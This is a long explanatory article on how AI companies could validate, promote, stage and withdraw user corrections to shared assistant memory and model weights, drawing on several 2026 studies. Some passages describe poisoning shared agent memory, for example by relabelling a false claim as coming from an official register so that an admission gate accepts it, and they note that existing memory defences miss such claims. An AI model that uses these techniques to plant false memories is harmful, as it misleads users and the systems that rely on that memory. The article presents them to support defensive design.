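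Suppose that five users each say whether a function was renamed, and each is right with probability 0.7. If they checked separately, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three users are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. If all five instead repeat the same forum post, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 70% of the time.

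Separate checking makes the majority less reliable when most people get the answer wrong. If each user has a 40% chance of being right, as might happen with a common misconception, the majority of five users is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, the majority of 101 is almost always right. Waiting for more votes makes a company more confident in both cases, and it usually can't tell from the votes alone which case it is in.

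### How many independent users a crowd is worth

Most groups of users fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Let r be the average correlation between two users' errors, and let v be the variance of one user's answer. The average of k users' answers then has variance

(v/k)[1 + (k − 1)r],

which is what we would get from

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent users. This number is the *effective sample size*. It equals k if r is 0, and 1 if r is 1. With 100 users and a correlation of 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. It can never exceed 1/r, so even a million such users would be worth only 3.3 independent ones.

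A correction from a different kind of user can add more evidence than another correction from the same kind. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between members of one online forum and 0.1 between members of different forums. Ten people from one forum then provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent users, and two people from different forums provide the same amount (2/1.1).

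In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. If a company asks several AI models to check a correction, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

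People seemed more independent. Across three sets of questions, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a misconception most of them shared would not have counted as an error. The ten labels were also drawn at random from everyone's answers to each question, which hides any tendency of two particular people to make the same mistakes. Both choices could make people look more independent than they are.

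### Working out who copied whom

Users seldom say where they learned something, so a system may have to infer copying from the pattern of their answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a method called copy-aware truth discovery for websites that copy from one another. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are therefore stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

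In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all five, source 2 about three and source 3 about two. Source 4 copies source 3 exactly, and source 5 copies source 3 with one mistake. A simple vote follows source 3 and its copies, so it gets the employers of three researchers wrong.

The method compares two sources question by question. The table uses the settings from the paper's main test on real data: an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

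| Answers from the two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 64% | 77% | × 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | × 0.2 |

With these settings, the odds of copying start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, so the odds fall to 0.25 × 1.2³ × 0.2² = 0.017, a probability of about 2%. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, which makes copying practically certain.

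A system must identify the false answers to detect copying, but it can't rely on a vote to identify them until it has accounted for the copying. Dong and colleagues start with a simple vote, estimate who copied whom, recount the votes with copies discounted, and repeat until the result settles. A matching answer from a known copier still counts as 0.2 of a vote, because the copier might have found it independently. If four users copied a fifth, their five matching corrections would count as 1.8 votes.

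The researchers tested the method on 877 online bookstores' lists of authors for 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. Simple voting gave the right authors for 71% of the 100 books, and discounting copies raised this to 83%. Giving more weight to accurate stores raised it to 87%, and treating similar lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. The stores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among the ten most copied was right only 58% of the time.

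Several things would make the method weaker for users' corrections:

- *Claims with only two possible answers.* A medicine is either safe with alcohol or not. If there is only one possible false answer, sharing it multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400.
- *Popular mistakes.* Programmers who remember a function's old name will give the same outdated answer without copying one another. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for false answers that are more common than others, but someone has to know or estimate how common they are.
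- *Too little overlap.* The researchers looked for copying between bookstores that had at least ten books in common. Two strangers who use the same assistant may never correct it on the same subject twice.
- *Deliberate disguise.* In a simulation with 25 other sources, even 1,000 sources that copied all their answers from one liar could not establish a false fact. When they copied only half their answers and made up the rest, six were enough.

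*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), a later account of the method, adds that the basic version considers only direct copying between two sources. Users may instead have learned a claim separately from the same video. They could still share many unusual errors, so the method might detect the connection, but only if they had made enough corrections. Another approach uses known links between sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that use records of who follows and reposts whom on Twitter. Similarly, an AI company that knows 20 users share a workplace might count their identical corrections as fewer than 20 votes.

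### Sending doubtful agreement to human reviewers

AI agents leave more detailed records than most websites do, which can make copying easier to trace. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, used such records to build GovMem, which decides whether lessons from agents' work should enter a long-term memory. It groups similar observations into a candidate lesson, then checks how many of them are independent. It counts observations as related if they came from the same prompt, tool or earlier event. GovMem also looks for contrary evidence and checks where the lesson applies. It then promotes the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

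The researchers tested GovMem on 120 candidates from their own project, mostly drawn from records of agents' work. People labeled which candidates were safe to promote. The table compares GovMem with four simpler rules. The counts for the rule that reviews all related support are calculated from its published rates.

| Rule | Promoted | Unsafe promotions | Sent to review | Safe lessons promoted |
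|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Count sources and check scope | 105 | 39 | 5 | 99% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 72 | 7 | 45 | 97% |
| Review all related support | 61 | 2 | 59 | 88% |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 | 45% |

GovMem reduced the share of promotions that were unsafe to 3.2%, compared with 37.1% for a method that counts sources and checks scope. But it sent 69% of the candidates to reviewers. A simpler rule, which sends a lesson to a person whenever its support is not clearly independent, did almost as well, at 3.3%. GovMem made one fewer unsafe promotion than this rule, but it required 24 more reviews and automatically promoted 29 fewer safe lessons. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler rule may be better for a company that has the capacity to do the reviews.

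Both rates also depend on very few mistakes. GovMem promoted only nine of the 35 candidates that the researchers had set aside for a final test, and one of those promotions was unsafe. That is a rate of 11%, with an uncertainty range of zero to 37.5%. Even if the overall rate of about 3% held elsewhere, it would be low enough for function names but far too high for medicines under the expected-value rule described earlier.

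The results were much worse on records of coding agents from outside the project. Human reviewers judged none of the 133 candidates they examined safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114 and wanted further review of the other 19. The researchers had chosen these candidates as a hard test, so the result doesn't mean that coding agents never produce a lesson worth sharing. The candidates included 72 that GovMem's approach had promoted and that already looked suspicious, and 11 that had passed a separate verification check.

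Most of these candidates failed because they contained no reusable lesson, a problem that had little to do with copying and that counting independent support can't fix. Some were standard messages from testing software, which the system had mistaken for proof that a lesson worked. Others were lists of files, descriptions of failed edits or an agent's account of one debugging session.

The human labels were also uncertain. Two reviewers each gave 133 candidates one of three labels, and they agreed on only 58.6% of them. They never both called a candidate safe. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or review it further. A company that relies on human review would need clear instructions for that choice, since it determines how much work the reviewers have.

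### What happens after a false claim gets in

Qi and colleagues planned to test how false memories affect later work but had not run the test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, from September 2026, has two parts.

The static part of the benchmark gives a system claims from public fact-checking collections and other sources, with evidence attached, and scores each decision against a fixed rule. The rule is to accept a supported claim if it has at least two independent sources. This tests whether the system follows the benchmark's policy, which is not quite the same as telling truth from falsehood.

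In the live part, six agents work together for six rounds and share a memory. All the facts are invented. In one scenario, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that the board chose Maro Dain. Two rounds later, an official register confirms Kyle. At each step, an admission rule decides which of the agents' claims enter the shared memory. At the end, another model answers a question using only that memory.

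The researchers compared eight rules, using Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5 as the agents. The table gives the range across the four models, in percent. The last column covers only scenarios that included a true answer.

| Rule for admitting a claim | Final answer was false | Final answer was true |
|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Admit everything | 32–47 | 65–77 |
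| Majority vote of the cited sources | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| AI judge | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Require two sources after removing near-duplicates | 11–18 | 17 |
| Copy detection, after Dong and colleagues | 11–18 | 15–17 |
| Review all related support | 11–18 | 13–17 |
| Require an authoritative type of source | 6–9 | 58–65 |

The three rules that remove or discount duplicates kept out many false claims, but they also kept out true ones. The rule that required two sources admitted only 5% to 13% of the true claims it was applied to, compared with 12% to 31% of the false ones. It admitted nothing in the 60 basic scenarios for each family. Some of those scenarios gave a second agent independent confirmation, but the rule checked the sources cited for each individual claim, so it probably never combined the two. A company that used such a rule would ignore the first programmer to report a renamed function,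 however good the evidence was.

The source-type gate did best overall. It admits a recent claim from an authoritative source, such as an official register, if nothing contradicts it. This reduced false final answers to 6–9%, and the model still answered most questions correctly.

When the memory contained a false claim and no true claim that contradicted it, the final model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the family. The model could not detect the error because the facts were fictional and the researchers had told it to use only the shared memory. An ordinary assistant might recognise a false claim about a common medicine, but it would be in much the same position as the test model if the claim concerned a software release too recent to be in its training data.

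The model did better when its memory also contained a competing true claim. With one false claim and at least one true one, it gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. All of these tests used scenarios like the one about the county board, in which an official source later confirmed the truth.

Two existing systems did little to keep false claims out. Mem0 merges duplicate memories, so it often merged a repeated false claim into the false memory it already held. A-MemGuard, a defence against bad memories, checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with existing memories. The false claims usually came with supporting text, so A-MemGuard rejected almost none of them for three of the families and 18% for the fourth.

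Trained classifiers may do better than hand-written rules. In the static test, two simple classifiers chose the benchmark's preferred action about 65% of the time, while the best hand-written rule managed 37%. But the classifiers needed all the evidence for each claim, so the researchers could not use them in the live test.

### Where the source-type gate fails

The gate depends on the label attached to a source. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues gave an agent a false claim and a reworded copy of it. When they labelled both as web text, the gate admitted neither. When they labelled the copy as a register document instead, the gate usually admitted it, and the final model gave the false answer 70% of the time. In a chat, a user could create the same problem by pasting a forum post and labelling it "from the official release notes". To prevent this, the system would have to fetch the release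 notes itself.

Official sources can also be wrong. When a separate document labelled as a register entry supported a false claim, the gate admitted the claim in 95% of runs. Some true claims have no official source. In scenarios without one, the gate admitted nothing, and the final model never gave the right answer. A user who discovers an undocumented bug would have the same difficulty getting a correction accepted.

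Better copy detection would solve only part of this. The rule that removed near-duplicates blocked every word-for-word copy but missed most reworded ones. A version that compared meanings let through only 10% of reworded false claims. The researchers also gave another version a full record of which sources had copied from which, information that no real system would have. It blocked all the copies but still admitted false claims in 95% of runs when two separate sources supported them. Independent sources can agree on something false, as with the five users who are each right 40% of the time.

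### How users' corrections may differ from agents' claims

GovMem and the Correlated Promotion Benchmark both test claims made by AI agents, so their error rates do not apply directly to human corrections. Users may supply more independent evidence than agents do. If five programmers at different companies run version 3 and each sees the old function name fail, none of them relies on another's word. Agents built on the same model and given the same documents have fewer ways to find out that they are wrong.

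Users' corrections, however, usually include less information about their sources than the agents' reports in the live test, which listed the documents behind each claim. A user who types "this medicine is safe with alcohol" may have read the leaflet or watched a video, and the message looks the same either way. Even the agents' reports were incomplete. The researchers told the agents to say when a claim relied on the shared memory, but Qwen's agents never did so in the basic scenarios.

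Users who send corrections may not represent everyone else. If 1,000 people read a correct answer and only the 50 who believe a popular myth object, every correction will support the myth. The company would need to ask a random sample of the other readers before treating the 50 corrections as the majority view.

Some of the apparent support for claims in a shared memory may come from agents reading that memory. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude's agents from reading the shared memory, the number of claims they proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run. Most of the proposals had evidently come from reading what was already there. The number of false claims admitted hardly changed, from 28 to 27, but this test used the rule that admits everything. A rule that counts supporters might give a different result, and the researchers did not test one.

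The same loop could form among people. An assistant tells a user about the renamed function, and the user later repeats the name as a correction in another chat. Unlike an outside observer, the company can check whether its own assistant gave the user the claim first, unless that record was lost in summarization.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The best large-scale evidence on human corrections comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X originally published notes by majority rule. In March 2022, it began to require agreement between raters with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

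X infers those points of view from the ratings. Its basic model predicts the rating that user u will give note n, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the baseline for all ratings, i_u is how lenient the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note seems after allowing for viewpoint. f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a line where people who tend to rate notes alike are close together. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a note passes the basic test for publication when i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

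An invented example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose μ is 0.2, nobody is unusually lenient, and every user is at either +1 or −1 on the line. Ninety users at +1 rate a note helpful, and ten at −1 rate it unhelpful. The values i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5 fit these ratings, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note fails the test despite 90% approval. Seventy percent of the users on each side rate a second note helpful, which gives i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, so X publishes it.

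Researchers judged 97% of 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID vaccines entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. These results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the rule, because the volunteers may write mostly accurate notes to begin with.

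The rule also leads to missed promotions, because it holds back many good corrections. *Community Notes* (2025) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement for publication. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of all notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

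Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, for which they knew which notes were really helpful. When 2,000 users each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic, much sparser ratings, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried. An AI company would probably have even sparser data, since users don't normally see or rate one another's corrections.

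In the simulations, a minority of hostile users could also block good notes. Once about 12% of users consistently gave helpful notes bad ratings, even without coordinating, the algorithm stopped publishing any of them. X's system tries to exclude people whose ratings often differ from the consensus, but by then the hostile users had shifted the consensus. Requiring broad agreement may therefore make it easier for a small group to block a true correction, even if it makes false ones harder to promote.

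The rule can account only for the kinds of disagreement that its model represents. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people differ along at least two lines. The first is left-right politics, and the second seems to be trust in institutions such as health agencies. X's model has only one line. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their helpfulness scores were low whether the model used one line or two.

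For a claim about a medicine, users' trust in health agencies probably matters more than their politics. Agreement between left-wing and right-wing users would be weak evidence if they all distrusted doctors and followed the same podcast. For the renamed function, it might be useful to compare programmers at different companies, and their politics would be irrelevant. An AI company could start with differences it already knows about, such as users' employer, country or software version, and test which ones predict that users will make different mistakes.

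## Checking, releasing and withdrawing a promoted correction

A correction with good independent support can still do harm if a company words it too broadly, releases it to everyone at once or cannot withdraw it. The table shows a six-step promotion procedure applied to two of the earlier examples. The medicine claim is false and should fail at step 3, but the later steps show what should happen if a reviewer passes it by mistake, perhaps after reading the leaflet for a product with a similar name.

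| Step | The renamed function | "This medicine is safe with alcohol" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim with its limits | "Version 3 of the library uses the new name. Version 2 uses the old one." | "Adults taking this product at this dose can drink alcohol, according to the current leaflet in this country." |
| 2. Keep the provenance | Five programmers at different companies saw the old name fail; keep the dates and error messages | One user said so and gave no source; the assistant disagreed |
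| 3. Check it against something outside the chat | Read the release notes and run a short program under both versions | Read the official leaflet and ask a pharmacist |
| 4. Release it in stages | 1% of programmers on version 3, then 10%, then the rest | Pharmacists who test the assistant, before any ordinary user |
| 5. Watch for harm | Count failed builds and edits that users undo | Have pharmacists review a sample of answers |
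| 6. Withdraw it if it is wrong | Remove the entry and whatever agents derived from it | Do the same at once, and warn everyone who received the advice |

Restating a correction often reveals missing details. "That function was renamed" leaves out the version, and the medicine claim leaves out the dose. If the company can't establish the limits within which a correction holds, it should keep the correction local.

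### Promotion after a project closes

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes AFS, an AI agent for scientific projects that run for tens of hours. In an earlier design, software guessed from each new claim's type whether it belonged to one project or to the whole organisation. The organisation's store accumulated 224 claims, none with a complete record of its promotion. The developers attribute this to guessing too early, because nobody knows while a project is running whether a conclusion will hold up or apply elsewhere.

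In the September 2026 design, every new record belongs to its project. It can reach the organisation's store only after the project has ended and the software has frozen the evidence. Promotion means writing a new record with its own identity. The new text states the project's settings as conditions for using the claim, makes sense without the project's files and explains why the claim should hold. If nobody can explain why it should hold, the claim isn't ready to be promoted. A record has seven required fields: subject area, statement, conditions, mechanism, practical advice, grounds for confidence and evidence.

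Software automatically promotes references, documented dead ends and repeat confirmations, but a person must approve conclusions and methods. A research group has to assign someone to make these decisions, about 5 to 15 a week. Sharing is also delayed, because other projects receive nothing from a project until it ends. The developers have not compared the design with others. They replayed one finished project and promoted three records from it, but have not yet shown that these records improve later work.

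Chats have no closing date, so an AI company would need a substitute. For the renamed function, it could wait until the programmer's change has passed its tests and been merged into the main code. The medicine claim has no comparable check, since drinking a glass of wine without a problem proves very little. That claim should apply only to that user unless the leaflet supports it.

### How a summary can lose the source

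Step 2 is hard because memory software summarises, and a summary can omit the source of a claim. Suppose a third party's report says that a user lives in Seattle, and the software saves "The user lives in Seattle." An agent might later use this to change the address on the user's account, although the user never mentioned Seattle. Zhan, Guo and colleagues call this *authority collapse* in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026). Their test, AuthMem-Bench, appeared in August 2026.

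The researchers built 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim, while in the other it comes only from a tool, an outside report or the assistant, and the user never endorses it. An agent may act on the claim only if the user stated it.

One study combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model turned at least some unendorsed claims into apparent user facts, decisions or standing rules. The remaining combination saved none of the unendorsed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with the source intact and turned 17.8% into apparent user facts, decisions or standing rules.

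Much of the apparent safety therefore came from leaving claims out. When the researchers marked claims as something to save, the models upgraded 55.8% of the unendorsed ones. Adding an instruction to record who had made the claim and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 9.9%.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a ready-made memory and a task. The table shows how often the agents took the action when it was forbidden and when it was permitted.

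| What the memory contained | Forbidden action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the agents hardly distinguished the two cases. Naming the source in ordinary words helped only a little, but a separate label helped a great deal.

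Those labels were correct by design. In a full test, the researchers had a model find the message that best supported each memory, and software set the label according to who had sent that message. The label then stayed with the memory. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed 140 permitted tasks instead of 139. On 70 pairs held back for a final test, forbidden actions fell from 10 to none.

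These labels record who said something, not whether it is true. The benchmark's policy treats anything the user states directly as authorised, which would include the medicine claim. A promotion record also needs a label for whether the speaker's word is enough to establish the claim. A user's word is enough for their own address or preferred units, but not for whether a drug is safe with alcohol.

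### Checking a shared memory each time an agent uses it

A claim that passed its check may later become wrong, so GitHub repeats the check. According to GitHub (2026), each shared memory about a repository contains a fact, a reason and citations to specific lines of code. Before an agent uses the memory, it reads those lines in the version of the code it is working on. If they contradict the memory, the agent should save a corrected one. GitHub also deletes memories that go unused for 28 days.

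This works well for the renamed function. If one team has moved to version 3 and another is still on version 2, the check should pass for the first team's code and fail for the second's, so each gets the right name. For the medicine, the assistant could reread the leaflet before answering.

GitHub tested the method by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and its agents detected the contradiction in every case. The post doesn't give the number of cases. A false memory would be harder to catch if its citation were real and seemed to support it, as with the leaflet for the similarly named product.

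### Releasing a correction in stages

In a *canary release*, a company gives a change to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. GitHub introduced Copilot's memory this way, first offering it only to users who opted in and running A/B tests. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the wider release in March.

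A company can also add a correction to one kind of storage at a time. It could put the new function name in shared memory first, where it is easy to withdraw, and train the weights on it later. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a policy under which an agent stops searching its text records for a skill only after the trained model has passed tests of that skill.

New shared weights need broader tests than a single text entry, because they combine many corrections. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule for such updates. The company fixes the new version and then tests it on fresh cases that played no part in developing it. If Δ is the change in average score, the company adopts the version only if

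Δ ≥ δ for at least one main goal, and Δ ≥ −ε for every protected ability,

where δ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε is the largest loss it will tolerate. Some requirements, such as limits on access to data, are absolute, so no gain in performance can make up for breaking them.

For protected abilities, Lonkar compares the new version with a fixed reference version rather than the previous one. If each update were allowed to lose one point against the version before it, the model could be 20 points worse after 20 updates. A fixed reference limits the total loss to one point until the company changes the reference.

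These tests need a lot of data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that Lonkar uses, a company needs about 2,400 fresh cases to be 95% confident that the measured change overstates the true one by no more than five points. Reducing that margin to one point requires about 60,000 cases. Testing several updates or allowing for an unreliable grader raises these numbers. Lonkar tested the statistical method only in a simulation, so the rule's value for a deployed agent is unknown.

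Conditions can also change during a release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a change in the data may corrupt the update meant to respond to it. In the weeks after version 3 comes out, complaints about the old function name would rise as people upgraded, whatever the assistant did. The company should therefore compare users with and without the correction in the same week. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic rollback triggers, such as an unusual pattern of tool use. For the function-name correction, a jump in failed builds would be a sensible trigger.

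A small release cannot rule out rare harm. If n users receive some advice and none comes to harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 users, that is 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. This assumes the company hears about every case. If it heard about only one in ten, the limit would be about 3%. A staged release is therefore a good safeguard for corrections about function names but a weak one for corrections about medicines, which depend almost entirely on the outside check. As Lonkar notes, restoring the old configuration does not undo what has already happened.

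### When a shared fact contradicts a personal memory

For preferences, the user's own memory should normally take priority. GitHub Copilot puts a user's personal instructions first, the repository's second and the organisation's last. According to *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code instead gives a project's instructions priority over the user's. Each order suits a different kind of work. Tom's naming rule should apply to his private scripts, and the project's rule to code that a whole team maintains. When Copilot reviews code, it uses only facts about the repository and leaves out personal preferences.

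For facts about the user's own life, the user's latest statement should prevail. If a shared directory lists Dr Vasquez as retired, the assistant should tell Maya and ask whether she has a new cardiologist before changing its saved memory about her.

On general facts, a checked shared fact should override a user's own note if the shared fact covers their situation. A note that the user considers a medicine safe with alcohol should not weaken the warning against combining them. But shared facts can go out of date. If Priya is using version 4 and the function has been renamed again, her error message is newer evidence. The system should use the latest name in her project and send her report for checking.

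Software should apply these rules before the memories reach the model. GitHub passes all the relevant instructions to Copilot, including those with lower priority, which leaves some of the choice to the model. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), models ignored an irrelevant personal preference only 6% to 38% of the time, while people did so 86% of the time in one version of the test.

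Users who reject a shared fact may occasionally be right, so the company needs somewhere to keep their objections. Miteski proposes that a personal memory should *mirror* its user in working matters such as vocabulary, but *compensate* for failings such as clinging to a false belief. A claim that contradicts an established entry waits in a buffer until a scheduled review, which compares the waiting claims with one another and with the established entries. Three claims that support each other can then challenge an entry that would have prevailed over any one of them alone. The review also temporarily removes influential entries to see whether the answers get worse.

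Miteski designed this for one person's notes and has not built it, but a company could adapt the buffer to a shared store. Each objector would keep a personal note, and a separate list would record the objection and its evidence for reviewers. Ordinary searches would skip this list, much as Kumiho, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), keeps outdated memories but leaves them out of normal retrieval. The first report of an undocumented bug would then stay on record, and the alcohol claim would not reach other users. Reviewers would still have to check whether three objections came from three sources or from one podcast.

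### Withdrawing text and its copies

If a promoted correction proves wrong, the company can withdraw it in several ways. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Method | What else the company or user loses | Where the error may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text entry | Nothing | Summaries, saved procedures, personal notes and backups |
| Delete the entry and everything derived from it | True information in the same summaries | Copies with no record of their origin |
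| Drop a per-user adapter | Everything else the adapter had learned | The adapter's training examples and any adapter trained to imitate it |
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | All later improvements to the weights | Text memories |
| Unlearn the claim | Some of the model's other abilities | The weights themselves, and text memories |

Even deleting a single entry can require care. According to the documentation for VS Code, a code editor that works with Copilot, deleting a repository fact in GitHub's settings removes it for everyone, but asking the agent to forget the fact only lowers its rating.

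Copies are the larger problem. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined six memory systems after someone deleted or corrected a source, or after a software interface changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. The share was highest, at 88.4% or more, after interface changes such as renamed functions.

The researchers' own method first withdraws everything derived from the faulty source. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and returns an item to use only after testing it. No outdated item stays in use if the provenance records are complete, but when the researchers removed 1% of the links between items and their sources, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. Much of the withdrawn material also never comes back. On one benchmark of tool use, the method restored 36.5% of the potentially repairable items after interface changes.

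Copies in personal stores are especially easy to miss. Suppose the assistant gave 10,000 programmers a wrong function name from a shared entry and saved a note about it for 2,000 of them. Deleting the shared entry leaves the 2,000 notes in place, and some of those programmers may later submit the wrong name as a correction. Software can mark all the notes as withdrawn if each contains the shared entry's ID, but a note loses that link when a summary turns "the assistant suggested this name" into "the user uses this name".

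Erasing private information is harder still, because someone may steal the files. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion methods against an attacker who had every stored file and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. Giving each item its own key reduced this only to 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories. With LinEra, the deletion system described earlier, the attacker recovered none. LinEra computes each memory's key from the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote that memory. Destroying one key therefore makes every later copy the model made unreadable, even in backups. It also makes unrelated memories unreadable if the model wrote them with the deleted text in view. If the user repeated the secret in another message, LinEra cannot erase that copy.

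Information may also remain recoverable after an assistant stops revealing it. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues' *MemCut* (2026), each of 456 invented secrets appears in a direct statement and can also be worked out from several ordinary messages. After the researchers deleted the statement and everything derived from it, systems that store each message separately still answered 57% to 60% of questions about the secrets through their normal search. When the same models received all the surviving evidence directly, they answered 96% to 99%. Even after ten further deletions chosen by a model, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable across the five memory designs tested.

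A false claim seldom needs such thorough erasure, since a copy in a backup that nobody reads won't mislead anyone. Deleting the claim completely may even be a mistake, because if the company keeps a record marked "withdrawn: contradicts the leaflet", the system can recognise the same claim when another user submits it.

### Removing a correction from the weights

Restoring a checkpoint, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, is the most dependable way to remove a correction from shared weights, but it also discards any later training, so the loss is smallest soon after the mistake. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, a company would lose about five cycles of training if it found the error after one day, and 144 if it found it after 30 days. It could repeat that training without the bad correction, but it would have to pay for it again.

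*Unlearning* is meant to remove particular content from a model without starting again from a checkpoint. It usually involves further training to make the unwanted answers less likely while preserving the model's other abilities. The effect often weakens under *quantization*, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to four bits.

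*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why unlearned knowledge returns when a model's weights are rounded. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning may change each weight by only about 0.000001, while the gap between neighbouring rounded values is about 0.00084. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before unlearning.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. None combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to four-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for a newer method. After rounding, its score for remaining knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on books. A company should therefore test for the withdrawn claim in the rounded version that its users will get.

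Unlearning also leaves text copies untouched. Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on an agent that had stored outdated information in a LoRA and in text memories.

| What the researchers repaired | Unwanted content suppressed in the LoRA | Later actions that used outdated information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 100% |
| The LoRA, by unlearning | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| The text memories | 12.5% | 0% |
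| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

Retraining the LoRA on the remaining data suppressed 91.8% of the unwanted content but took 8.4 times as much computation as the unlearning method in the table.

A company might accept incomplete unlearning of a wrong function name, because a failed build soon reveals the mistake and a shared memory can supply the right name. For the medicine claim, it should restore the earlier checkpoint, even though this loses the later improvements, because some people who still get the wrong answer will act on it.
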